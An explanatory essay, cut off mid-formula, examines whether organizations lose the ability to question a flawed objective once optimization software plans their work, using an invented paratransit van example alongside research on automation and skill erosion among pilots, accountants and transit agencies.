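# Do organizations lose the ability to question objectives once optimization software plans their work?

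## What does it mean for an organization to question an objective?

Optimization software searches possible plans for the one that scores best on a stated objective, within stated limits. Parcel carriers and postal services use it to plan routes, employers use it to draw up staff rosters, and transport agencies use it to schedule paratransit, which is shared door-to-door transport, usually booked ahead, for people who cannot use ordinary buses and trains. The underlying mathematics became prominent during the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union were looking for the best large-scale policies that a limited budget would allow, in matters ranging from wood production to the allocation of air forces (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, 2023).

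Before the software, people did this planning by hand. A dispatcher who plans the day's van runs with a map and a telephone learns a lot about riders, drivers and roads. The worry is that once software plans the runs, staff may stop learning what they need to know to see that the objective is wrong or the plans are wasteful. There is now a similar worry about the people who oversee advanced AI. Whether the worry about planning software is justified depends mostly on what has happened in particular organizations, but also on what it means to see that an objective is wrong, which a small invented example can clarify.

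### One van and three riders

An agency has one van to take three riders to a health centre next door to its depot. The van leaves the depot at 8:00. Ortiz lives 10 minutes up the road, and Bell and Chen share a building 35 minutes beyond Ortiz. Each rider takes 5 minutes to board and another 5 to get off. Ortiz has booked a pickup between 8:00 and 8:30, and Bell and Chen have booked theirs between 8:45 and 9:15.

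| Plan | Order of stops | Van's working time | Ortiz's ride | Pickup windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ortiz, Bell and Chen, centre | 120 minutes | 90 minutes | All met |
| B | Ortiz, centre, Bell and Chen, centre | 140 minutes | 10 minutes | All met |
| C | Bell and Chen, Ortiz, centre | 120 minutes | 10 minutes | An hour late for Ortiz |

Ride time here starts when the van leaves a rider's stop and ends when it reaches the centre. Bell and Chen ride for 45 minutes under plans A and B, but arrive 25 minutes later under B. Under plan C they ride for 50 minutes because they wait aboard while Ortiz boards. Software that minimizes the van's working time rejects plan C because it breaks a pickup window, and chooses A over B. Under plan A, Ortiz, who lives ten minutes from the centre, takes an hour and a half to get there.

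The *objective* is the quantity the software must maximize or minimize, here the van's working minutes. A *constraint* is a condition a plan must meet, such as a pickup window. A *parameter* is a number someone enters into the model, such as the 5 minutes for boarding. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the organization cares about. Van minutes are a fair proxy for the cost of the service but not for its quality.

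Proxies of this kind can do harm at scale. Laufer and colleagues discuss a risk algorithm that was used on 200 million Americans a year to distribute health services. It predicted each patient's future health costs as a proxy for health needs. Because Black patients had historically had less access to care, the algorithm recommended fewer of them for medical resources. Proxies can also cause harm without computers. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), first published in 1975, describes an insurer that judged the accuracy of its claims payments by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. New staff soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" because underpaid customers complained, while overpaid ones mostly kept quiet.

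*Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) defines optimization as choosing an object *x* from a set *M* such that *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*m*) for every *m* in *M*. For the van, *M* contains the plans that meet the pickup windows, and *f* is the negative of the working time, so *f*(A) = −120 and *f*(B) = −140. Ortiz's 90 minutes are not part of this calculation, and they would not be even if a program ran it perfectly on a far faster computer.

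### Three questions about the same plan

Someone at the agency who is uneasy about plan A could be asking whether it is the best plan for the stated objective, whether the parameters are right, or whether the objective itself is right.

Computation can identify the best plan for a given objective. Any plan requires 90 minutes of driving to Bell and Chen's building and back, plus 30 minutes for three boardings and three alightings, so no plan can take less than 120 minutes. Plan A takes exactly 120, so no plan can beat it on this objective. The proof uses *relaxation*, which means dropping a constraint, in this case the pickup windows. Dropping a constraint cannot make the shortest time longer, so the shortest time without the windows is a lower bound on the shortest time with them.

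Real problems are much larger. Twenty stops allow more than two quintillion orders, so planners often settle for an approximate answer. A good approximation method guarantees that its answer lies within some factor of the best possible one. Laufer and colleagues warn that people who skip this guarantee may unknowingly use a plan that is far from optimal. They expect this lapse most in private settings that prioritize fast product development. Where no guarantee exists, a second team can still solve the same problem by another method and compare the scores, which is *re-optimization*. Neither check requires knowing anything about Ortiz. If someone thought to ask, an agency that had forgotten how to plan by hand could still hire a consultant to work out how many van hours it wastes.

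Parameters are different because they can be checked by measurement on the street. Suppose that Ortiz uses a heavy powered wheelchair and takes 15 minutes to board. Plan B then reaches Bell and Chen at 9:25, ten minutes after their window closes, although the screen still shows it as on time. Someone could find the mistake by timing the boarding, but not by doing more computing with the same wrong number. Optimization can even favour plans that rely on such mistakes. Laufer and colleagues quote a finding from finance that software for choosing investments systematically favours the assets with the largest errors in their estimated returns, since an overestimate makes an asset look like a bargain. Routing software likewise favours a stop with too little boarding time, because the stop looks quicker to serve than it is.

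The pickup window is also worth questioning. If Ortiz's appointment is at 10:30 and the early booking was only a precaution, Ortiz may be happy with a 9:30 pickup. That would allow plan C, which combines the van time of plan A with the short ride of plan B. A dispatcher who talks to Ortiz every week might know this, but the booking system records only the time, without the reason for it.

Suppose, though, that the window is firm and the agency must choose between A and B. It could include riders' time in the objective by minimizing van minutes plus *w* times the three riders' total ride time, where *w* is the number of van minutes that one minute of a rider's time is worth. Plan A scores 120 + 180*w* and plan B scores 140 + 100*w*, so plan B wins whenever *w* is greater than 0.25. Software can calculate that threshold instantly, but it cannot determine *w*, because *w* depends on how much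 the agency ought to value the time of riders like Ortiz relative to its own budget.

The agency could use facts to help set *w*, by surveying its riders or looking up what people pay for quicker journeys. It would still have to decide whose answers count and how to weigh them against the budget, and if it handed that decision to another optimization, it would need an objective for that one too. Carissimo and Korecki describe this regress and conclude that choosing "is a moral process, not a computational one." The van example requires only the weaker claim that a program that compares plans by *f* has nothing to compare *f* with.

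A constraint does not remove the need to choose either. A rule that no rider may spend more than 60 minutes aboard would eliminate plan A, but someone must choose that limit, and below it the software would treat a 59-minute ride as no worse than a 10-minute one. Laufer and colleagues observe that optimal solutions tend to "bump up against" constraints, meeting them only minimally. They also point out that calling a plan "optimal" does not by itself justify it. If the software were set to maximize the objective instead of minimizing it, the worst available plan would be the optimal one.

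*Questioning an objective* means noticing that the stated objective differs from what the organization wants and being able to say how. For example, staff at a van service would be questioning its objective if they said, "We count the van's time and ignore the rider's." Feeling uneasy about a plan or asking for better software is not enough.

### Knowing more than the model holds

People may notice a problem with an objective partly through what the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowing. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), whose first examples were riding a bicycle and swimming. A cyclist keeps upright without being able to say how, and may even hold a wrong theory of it. Polanyi thought skilled judgment works similarly. Medical students read the symptoms of diseases in textbooks, but the reading is useless until they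 have learned to apply it at the bedside, and taxonomists need years of practice before they can reliably classify new insect specimens. In each case the expert relies on many small clues while attending to the whole they form, not to each clue separately.

A dispatcher's sense that a run "looks wrong" could be knowledge of this sort, or it could be something more ordinary that nobody has bothered to write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* reproduces a definition by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie that covers both, under which tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly." The parenthesis matters in practice. Before the dispatcher retires, an agency could record in a database that Ortiz dislikes long rides, but it would be much harder to record a feel for which combinations of riders, weather and roadworks will go badly. Polanyi allowed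 that close study can reveal some hidden elements of a skill, but insisted that such study is always incomplete.

In *What Is an Organization That It May Learn?*, the organizational learning theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguish two kinds of learning. In *single-loop learning*, people correct errors by changing their methods or assumptions while the values behind them stay fixed. In *double-loop learning*, the values change as well. They take the distinction from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby and illustrate it with a thermostat. Opening and closing a valve to hold a set temperature is single-loop learning, and changing the setting resembles double-loop learning. An agency does single-loop learning when it corrects Ortiz's boarding time from 5 minutes to 15, and double-loop learning when it begins to count riders' time.

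Argyris and Schon's main example is a chemical firm that sets up a research division to produce growth. The division succeeds, but its inventions do not fit the firm's existing business, and to exploit them the firm would have to learn to sell consumer goods. Managers discover that they also require predictability, which they may never have stated, and that the conflict between the two requirements gets worse as the division performs better. Plan A has the same structure, since improving the software's search only makes it better at saving van minutes to Ortiz's disadvantage. Argyris and Schon add that the managers may find a new strategy that satisfies both requirements, which would be a single-loop solution to what had looked like a double-loop problem. Plan C is such a solution, and it depends on someone knowing that Ortiz would accept a later pickup.

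Double-loop learning does not guarantee improvement. Argyris and Schon say that the new values may be undesirable. For example, an agency that stopped counting van hours might run out of money.

### The claim, link by link

With these terms in place, the worry about optimization software becomes a chain of four links:

1. People who plan by hand learn things that the model omits.
2. Software ends that practice.
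3. The knowledge then disappears from the organization.
4. Bad objectives therefore last longer than they otherwise would.

The chain describes a form of *skill erosion*, the gradual loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a system does the task. Each step in the chain can fail separately.

Planning by hand may teach less than its supporters think. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, argued that people free up attention by making their skills automatic, and that these skills then become rigid and hard to change. A dispatcher with twenty years' experience might know every rider and never have wondered whether van hours were the right thing to save. Staff may also keep much of the practice when software does the planning. Where they handle cancellations, take calls from angry riders and make *overrides* (changes to the software's plan),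 they still see cases that the model leaves out.

Argyris and Schon note that when only certain individual "carriers" hold an insight, the organization loses it when they leave, most often in small firms where staff come and go. An article in The Independent describes an extreme case, in which nuclear weapons designers die without training successors. Their tacit knowledge would die with them, and others could recover it only through a process much like the original invention. In a milder case, an accounting firm automated one of its tasks and lost the skill. But a paratransit agency has many carriers, including Ortiz and the drivers who see how long Ortiz sits in the van.

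The inference that organizations keep objectives longer once they lose knowledge is the weakest part of the argument. It assumes that organizations with that knowledge tend to abandon bad objectives. Organizations kept bad objectives long before they had optimization software, as Kerr's insurer did, and operations researchers, who build optimization models, have themselves warned against solving the wrong problem well.

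### Other reasons why nobody objects

If everyone can see that an objective is bad and no one challenges it, the organization may have lost the ability to question objectives, but at least three other explanations fit equally well.

The organization may never have had the knowledge. If the agency's dispatchers always filled vans by the quickest route and never heard how the rides went, they did not lose that knowledge to the software. It is also possible that people at the bottom had the knowledge and those at the top never did. Argyris observed that people close to the work use information that is concrete, personal and partly tacit. Senior managers need figures abstract enough to compare across many settings, and such figures leave the tacit part out. A director who receives a monthly total of van hours has never known about Ortiz, with or without software. Argyris thought that most management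 information systems served only single-loop learning. He described a newspaper whose executives installed a new financial system, hoping to calm their rivalries. A year later some errors had gone, but the harder ones were hidden inside the new system.

Staff may have seen the fault and kept quiet, or spoken up without being heard. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees and found that most had at some time kept a concern from their bosses. Psych Safety's summary of the study gives the number as 34, with only about half saying they generally felt comfortable speaking up. The belief that speaking up would make no difference was the third most common reason for silence, according to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*. The interviewees were part-time business students in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising,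 so the proportions may not hold for dispatchers or van drivers, but the study does establish that employees' silence is weak evidence that they were unaware of a problem.

Software can make this kind of silence matter more even when no knowledge is lost. A dispatcher who plans by hand can drop Ortiz off first and tell no one. The written objective stays bad, but the dispatcher works around it every morning. Once software builds the runs, the same dispatcher must override the plan or argue with a manager, and may do neither. The dispatcher still has the knowledge but has lost the discretion to act on it, though a manager could restore that discretion in an afternoon.

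Managers may also know that the objective differs from the official goal and prefer it that way. Kerr listed hypocrisy among the causes of bad reward systems, by which he meant that the person handing out rewards may be getting the behaviour they want, whatever the official line. His example was American judges who promise in their campaigns to be tough on crime while defence attorneys pay for much of the campaigning. Similarly, an agency may promise dignified travel in its brochure but want to keep travel cheap. Laufer and colleagues point out that a model's equations are the same whether its designer forgot a value or deliberately left it out, so only evidence from outside the model can show which happened.

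The preference need not be cynical. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied to Kerr that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that it can be wiser to train people to handle the contradiction than to demand a consistent system. Their examples include police forces, which officially fight crime but whose officers also do a great deal of useful social work. If they are right, a crude objective may be sensible as long as a capable person mediates between it and the public, so an organization has some reason to be careful about removing that person.

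### Telling these apart from real loss

To show that an organization lost knowledge, one must first show that it had it, and the best evidence is the work it did before the software. If an agency's old handwritten runs kept short trips short even when that took more van time, its dispatchers knew something that the objective left out. If the old runs also kept people like Ortiz on the van for ninety minutes, there was probably little knowledge to lose.

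The next step is to find out what staff can see today when they can speak without risk. A researcher could show current dispatchers a set of plans, some with a fault in the objective and some with a plain routing error, and ask them in private what is wrong. People who have been silenced will identify the fault in the objective and explain it, and their old emails, grievances and override records may show that they did so years ago. People who have lost the skill, or who joined too late to learn it, will miss that fault or sense trouble without being able to name it. The test should include both kinds of fault because a dispatcher might still spot a wasteful detour long after losing any sense of what the detours are for.

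Managers need a different test, which is to show them the ride times next to the van hours and see what they do. If they hadn't known the ride times, they should at least reopen the question once they see them. If they have had the figures for years, or wrote a contract that pays by the van hour and ignores ride times, ignorance is a poor explanation of their behaviour.

The hardest part is separating the effect of the software from that of staff cuts, because an agency may buy software and cut staff in the same year. A dispatcher who leaves because of the cuts takes away as much knowledge as one whom the software replaced. A useful comparison is an agency that lost as many experienced people but kept planning by hand. If newcomers there eventually learned to see what was wrong with plan A, and newcomers who used the software did not, the lack of planning practice would be the most likely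 cause.

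## How does an organization forget a task it has automated?

People forget how to do work they no longer do. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied this to industrial plants where a computer runs the process and human operators stand by to take over. Engineers automate such plants partly because they consider operators unreliable, yet they leave the operators with whatever the engineers could not work out how to automate, including rescuing the process when something unusual goes wrong. Rescuing the process takes more skill than routine control, and operators used to build that skill by doing the routine control that the computer now does.

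Bainbridge gave two reasons why the knowledge fades. People recall best what they use often. Operators also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so a classroom course without practice teaches them little they can use. An experienced operator may become inexperienced after years of monitoring. Bainbridge also reported concern that the automated plants of the day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand. If so, a plant could look safe until those people retired.

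Monitoring is a poor substitute for practice. Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster. No person can check in real time that the computer is following its rules, so a monitor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the engineers installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why they should trust human judgment to check it.

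A van dispatcher can do part of the task. A second computer can check the route, and the dispatcher can still see that ninety minutes is too long a ride for Ortiz. Questioning an objective requires this judgment of what is acceptable, which depends on knowing the riders and the roads. A planning office also has more time than a control room. An agency can take a week to rethink a schedule, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed.

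*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies and does not measure how much skill anyone lost. The best place to look for such measurements is in studies of pilots.

### Which skills fade

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400 in a NASA flight simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. The experimenters switched off different parts of the automation and scored how the pilots performed.

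The pilots had kept most of their skill at reading instruments and flying by hand. Only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they went off course on just 1 of 48 assigned courses. They missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot.

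Navigation went much worse. The experimenters took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft along its route and sets up each new leg. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead, a skill they had all learned in training but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the equipment correctly, but 7 misplaced the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing, 3 descended below the minimum altitude, and 6 flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots still knew how to use the equipment but had stopped regularly checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what had to happen next.

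The experimenters also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then made three instruments fail.

| Fault | Said that something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

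Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they were much worse at working out what it was, and many got into trouble first. Twelve followed the lagging altimeter away from their assigned altitude, and 15 followed the false airspeed until the stall warning went off. Questioning an objective requires both noticing a problem and identifying it. A dispatcher with the same pattern of skills would feel uneasy about plan A without being able to say that it ignores riders' time.

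About every two minutes, the experimenters asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills only if they pay attention to what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but the study had only 16 pilots, and it didn't experimentally control their attention, so the correlations could also mean that inattentive people navigate badly with or without automation.

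The experiment has no record of how well the same pilots navigated before they flew automated aircraft, so it shows which skills were weak but not how much they had declined. To measure decline directly, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer in 1971 trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight. Planning van runs consists almost entirely of remembering, keeping track and spotting what does not fit, so if dispatchers are like pilots, their skill is the kind that fades without practice.

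### An accounting firm without its software

The fullest account of a whole organization forgetting a task is *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a study of a Finnish accounting firm. It draws on 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at the firm, two at its software supplier and one at the national association of accounting firms. The researchers had set out to ask about automation in general and came across the loss of skill by accident.

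The task was accounting for fixed assets such as buildings, cars and machinery, whose cost a company writes off over several years. The amount written off in the company's accounts can differ from the amount in its tax return, so someone must track the difference for years. Otherwise it grows and becomes hard to trace. The law and the tax office offer little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mostly by doing it.

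In 2008 the firm bought a program that did nearly all of this work. Accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the figures and filled in a form that looked like the tax office's own. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and one accountant copied and pasted these answers into her replies. The program made so few mistakes that correspondence with the tax office almost stopped.

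The firm took precautions when it adopted the software, but the accountants still lost the skill. The program had a function that showed how it calculated its figures, which the accountants rarely used. The supplier offered training, and managers appointed one accountant as the "key user," who attended outside courses and taught colleagues about rule changes. One accountant recalled tuning out during the internal training, since the software would handle any change in the law anyway. Managers encouraged the other accountants to attend outside courses but did not require it, and they never tested what anyone knew.

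Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call this attitude *complacency*, which means assuming that all is well without knowing whether it is. The accountants' assumption was reasonable, because the program was reliable and they had plenty of other work.

In 2015 senior managers withdrew the program because they wanted one accounting system for the whole company. The system they chose had no special function for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The key user, who disliked the decision, soon left. Some months later the tax office and clients began to ask why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been allocating the depreciation differences, which the old program had always done automatically. Some of the accountants had not known the step existed. The firm had to call in the old program's supplier to trace the missing amounts, while a client demanded to know how it could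 trust the figures.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same case, reports that before the change the accountants told the firm which features they wanted in the new system. They could not name everything they would need, because they did not know everything the old system did. The people preparing the change left out the allocation function, which they took for a "luxury feature." One accountant remembered that a year passed before anyone noticed.

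The accountants recovered their skills slowly. They opened old client files in what remained of the program and exported its forms to spreadsheets to work out how it had calculated the figures. They also studied the manual and the tax rules, and consulted colleagues in other departments. Managers organized workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and told the accountants to write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the program was withdrawn, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The firm could recover what it had lost, but it needed the old records and the supplier's help to do so.

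### The loops behind the loss

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use four feedback loops to explain why the safeguards failed. They adapted the loops from a pattern the management writer Peter Senge called "shifting the burden," in which a quick fix weakens the lasting one, as when a tired person drinks coffee instead of sleeping.

Accountants can lighten a burdensome task in two ways. They can do it attentively until they are good at it, which takes time, or they can give it to software, which helps at once. These are the first two loops, and a firm can run both together. But relying on the software can make the accountants complacent. They then pay less attention and lose skill, which makes the task harder for them and gives them more reason to rely on the software. Managers can add to the problem through a similar loop. When the software improves the firm's results, they see no reason to enforce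 training, and the accountants pay still less attention.

The explanation function did little good because reading the explanations was up to the accountants, and the software was so reliable that they no longer had a reason to. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the explanations may even have encouraged reliance, since the accountants knew they could always look things up later.

The case is limited to one firm, and only four of the people interviewed had experienced the erosion themselves. The researchers arrived after the program was gone and had to rely on memories. Their two papers differ on how long the firm had used it, seven years in the later paper and more than a decade in the earlier one. Professional accountants who later reviewed the loops found them relevant to their own work, but this does not show that the loops caused what happened at the firm.

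The most important limit of this case as evidence about questioning objectives is that the program was right. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, told Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating…*, that it was in a way "too perfect." The accountants forgot how to carry out a task, but there was no bad objective for them to notice. The luxury feature episode comes closest to showing a lost ability to question an objective. The accountants had to say what was wrong with a specification that someone else had drawn up, and they could not, because they no longer knew what the work involved.

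### Departures, comparisons and reasons

Besides lacking practice, the accounting firm lost most of its remaining knowledge of fixed assets when the key user resigned. If several colleagues do the same work, the others can usually cover for one who leaves, but the software had let the firm manage with a single expert. Managers did not regard this as a major risk, because the software's output stayed just as good however few people understood it.

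The accountants also had nothing to compare the output with. When the head of the unit asked one of them where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report. While people still plan by hand, an agency can compare their plan with the software's and ask about the differences. If the dispatcher's plan drops Ortiz off first and the software's does not, someone has to explain why, and may discover that the software ignores ride times. Once nobody plans by hand, there are no such differences to ask about. Re-optimization cannot replace this comparison, because a second program with the same objective would also keep Ortiz aboard for ninety minutes, and the agreement between the two programs might look like confirmation.

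Finally, an organization can keep using a setting after everyone who knows the reason for it has left. At the accounting firm, the supplier kept track of changing tax rules and built them into software updates. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues warn that such dependence gives a supplier bargaining power, and the firm did end up paying the supplier's consultants to help with a task its own staff had once done. The accountants could still look up the tax rules, which are public, but some settings in scheduling software have no public source. For example, an installer might set boarding time at 5 minutes because the agency's vans have ramps. If the agency later buys vans with slower lifts, and the only record of the reason is in the installer's files, the 5-minute setting may stay in the model for years, and dispatchers may assume it reflects how long riders need to board.

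### Newcomers who never learned

One of the accountants had never done fixed assets before the program arrived, so she could not have forgotten how to do them by hand. Skill erosion includes this failure to learn, which may matter more than forgetting. An experienced accountant who is out of practice can refresh a skill, but someone who never had it must learn it from the beginning, perhaps with nobody left to teach it.

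Newcomers pick up much of a trade by working next to someone who is good at it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites a study of a Fortune 500 firm in which younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Ide's paper develops a mathematical model of what happens to an economy when machines take over beginners' work.

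In the model, people live for two periods, as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and comes away with exactly that expert's skill. An expert's project consists of *N* units of routine work. Machines do *I* of them, better than novices would, and novices do the remaining *N* − *I*, so each expert trains *N* − *I* people. Only the more skilled experts find it worthwhile to produce anything. Because each of them trains more than one novice, their methods spread and the economy grows. In the long run, output multiplies each period by

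(*N* − *I*)^*θ*

where *θ*, a number between 0 and 1, is larger when the very best experts are further ahead of the rest.

Now suppose that machines learn to do a further *Δ* units. Let *r* be the share of novice places that each expert keeps, so that *r* = (*N* − *I* − *Δ*)/(*N* − *I*), and let machines be *m*/*h* times as productive as novices. After *t* periods, output compared with what it would have been without the change is

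(*m*/*h*)^*Δ* × *r*^−(1 − *θ*) × *r*^(*θt*)

The first factor is the gain from replacing novices with better machines. The second is also a gain, because the displaced novices go to less skilled experts, who can now go into business. But those novices learn from worse teachers and become worse teachers themselves. The last factor is the resulting loss, which starts at zero and compounds each period.

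Ide illustrates the result with *N* = 2.7, *I* = 1, *Δ* = 0.5, *θ* = 0.5 and machines twice as productive as novices, values not estimated from data. Output jumps by 68 percent at once, while growth drops from 30 percent a period to a little under 10. By the third period output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines, and the gap widens from then on. In the model, automation can damage the passing on of skill merely by reducing how many novices work with the best people, even when every novice still has a job and gets practice.

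In the model, ambitious novices cannot pay the best experts to keep them on, because they have no savings and no bank will lend against knowledge that it can neither inspect nor repossess. They can offer only their labour, which the machines have made less valuable. Experts therefore ignore part of the future cost when they automate. If the future is given enough weight, society ends up worse off than if nobody had adopted the new machines.

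Ide shows that this result depends on several assumptions and can reverse. If machines free enough of an expert's time, the expert can run more projects and may train more novices in total. New technology may also create new work for beginners. If the automated tasks taught novices nothing, automating them does not reduce the skill that experts pass on. There is still little direct evidence about where displaced beginners end up.

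How much a dispatch office forgets depends largely on which planning tasks teach its staff something. Dispatchers probably learn very little from typing addresses into a form, but they learn a good deal from deciding whether to collect Ortiz or Bell first, beside a colleague who knows them both. Optimization software takes over that decision. However, "skill" in Ide's model means the ability to produce more. A dispatcher with twenty years' practice at saving van minutes will pass that habit on to apprentices as faithfully as any insight into what riders need.

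### What it costs to notice late

How much this matters depends on how long faults last. Suppose a fault costs *c* a day, and each day someone notices it with probability *p* and fixes it that evening. Let *D* be the average number of days it lasts. It always lasts one day, and with probability 1 − *p* it continues into the next, when it can again be expected to last *D* more days. So *D* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*D*, which gives *D* = 1/*p*, and the fault costs *c*/*p* on average. If staff become half as likely to notice it each day, the average cost doubles.

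In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, planning software saves an agency $300 a day. A new fault appears every 100 days on average, whether people or software make the plans, and each fault costs $200 a day until someone notices it. Staff who plan by hand have a 10 percent chance of noticing a given fault each day.

| | Chance of noticing, per day | Average life of a fault | Cost of one fault | Cost of faults, per day | Net gain from software, per day |
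|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning by hand | 10% | 10 days | $2,000 | $20 | n/a |
| Software, staff as alert as before | 10% | 10 days | $2,000 | $20 | $300 |
| Software, some skill lost | 2% | 50 days | $10,000 | $100 | $220 |
| Software, more skill lost | 0.625% | 160 days | $32,000 | $320 | $0 |
| Software, most skill lost | 0.4% | 250 days | $50,000 | $500 | −$180 |

Even if the agency's staff take five times as long to notice faults, the software keeps nearly three quarters of its benefit. If they take 160 days, the software saves nothing, but the agency's reports may still show a saving of $300 a day because staff can't record the cost of faults they haven't noticed. A delay that long is plausible. One accountant recalled that the missing allocations at the Finnish firm went unnoticed for a year.

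Several things could move the break-even point. Software may make fewer faults than people do, as it did at the accounting firm. If it halves the number of faults, staff can take 320 days to notice each one before the saving disappears. Riders notice faults too, and if their complaints alone gave the agency a 2 percent chance of discovering a fault each day, the average fault would last no more than 50 days, no matter how much the dispatchers forgot. If dispatchers who planned by hand would also have taken 160 days to notice a fault, the software did not cause the delay.

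The hardest number to estimate is *c* for a bad objective. When a boarding time is wrong, vans run late, and the agency can count the late vans. The cost of keeping Ortiz aboard for ninety minutes depends on how much the agency thinks it should value Ortiz's time, and an agency that has never considered this will record the cost as zero.

### Forgetting by contract

Organizations can forget a task by paying outsiders to do it, even if they buy no software. American public transport agencies have done this with the management of construction projects. SSTI's *Transit projects don’t have to cost this much* (2026) quotes the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which found that public agencies had handed a large share of their core work to consultants over 40 years. The agencies now pay a markup for expertise and have less of it in-house.

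New York University's Transit Costs Project studied the consequences in *The New York Case Study Report*, which found the first phase of the Second Avenue Subway, a new line in Manhattan, 10 times as expensive as the Turkish subways in the study. The researchers warn that they compared only a few projects and that no two are alike. According to a passage in London Reconnections' *Public transport consultants gone wild, escalating rail costs*, the consultants kept the knowledge gained in that first phase. Many of the agency's most experienced managers, "who learned by doing," had retired or moved to private firms, so the agency had little of the experience it had paid for to draw on in the second phase.

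Lost expertise does not explain the whole difference in cost. The project's recommendations, listed in Marron Institute's *Transit Costs Project Releases*, cover politics, procurement, labour and design as well as agencies' internal capacity. Eno Center for Transportation's *Building the Public Sector Workforce Capacity to Build Transit Better*, which draws on case studies in Seattle, Los Angeles, Minneapolis and Denver, also points to a shortage of capable staff inside the agencies. It places the problem among the agencies' own project managers and overseers, and finds that construction workers are not a main cause of high costs and delays in most places. Some agencies, including LA Metro, kept their staff in practice through long-running construction programmes, which, according to the report, built up the agencies' own capacity.

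The transit agencies lost knowledge in much the same way as the accounting firm, though optimization played no part. Consultants did the work, newcomers had less chance to learn it, experienced people left, and the agencies then had to buy back knowledge they had once had or had helped to pay for. But a consultant can be asked for reasons and may object to a bad brief, whereas scheduling software returns a plan for whatever objective it is given. An agency that hires a consultant can still end up ignorant, but someone has done the work and thought about it. When software makes the plans, there may be no such person, even at the supplier, whose engineers know how the search works but may never have dealt with riders.

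Contracting work to outsiders, like cutting staff, can cause an agency to lose knowledge. If the agency buys software in the same year, people may blame the software for the loss.

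## What happened when paratransit agencies let software build their schedules?

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires American agencies that run ordinary buses or trains to offer paratransit too. According to *Improving Capacity Planning for Demand-Responsive Paratransit Services* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2008), an agency must accept bookings for the next day, may charge at most twice the ordinary fare, and may not limit the amount of service or prioritize trips by purpose. The main way left to save money is to carry more riders in each hour a van is out, and agencies buy scheduling software to help them do it.

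### The dial-a-ride problem

Operations researchers call the planning task the *dial-a-ride problem*. Suppose that *n* riders have booked trips, and that rider *i* boards at stop *i* and gets off at stop *n* + *i*. The software has to choose routes and times:

- *x*(*i*, *j*, *k*) is 1 if van *k* drives directly from stop *i* to stop *j*, and 0 if it does not.
- *B*(*i*) is the time at which a van starts serving stop *i*.

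A plan must meet these constraints:

- Exactly one van visits each pickup stop, and the same van later visits that rider's drop-off stop.
- If a van drives from stop *i* to stop *j*, then *B*(*j*) ≥ *B*(*i*) + *s*(*i*) + *t*(*i*, *j*), where *s* is the time riders need to board or get off and *t* is the driving time.
- Each pickup falls inside its window, so *e*(*i*) ≤ *B*(*i*) ≤ *l*(*i*).
- No ride is longer than a limit *R*. Rider *i*'s ride time is *L*(*i*) = *B*(*n* + *i*) − *B*(*i*) − *s*(*i*).
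- No van carries more people or wheelchairs than it has room for.

Among the plans that meet the constraints, the software looks for the one with the smallest value of

*H* + *w* × (sum of all *L*(*i*)) + *v* × (sum of all *D*(*i*))

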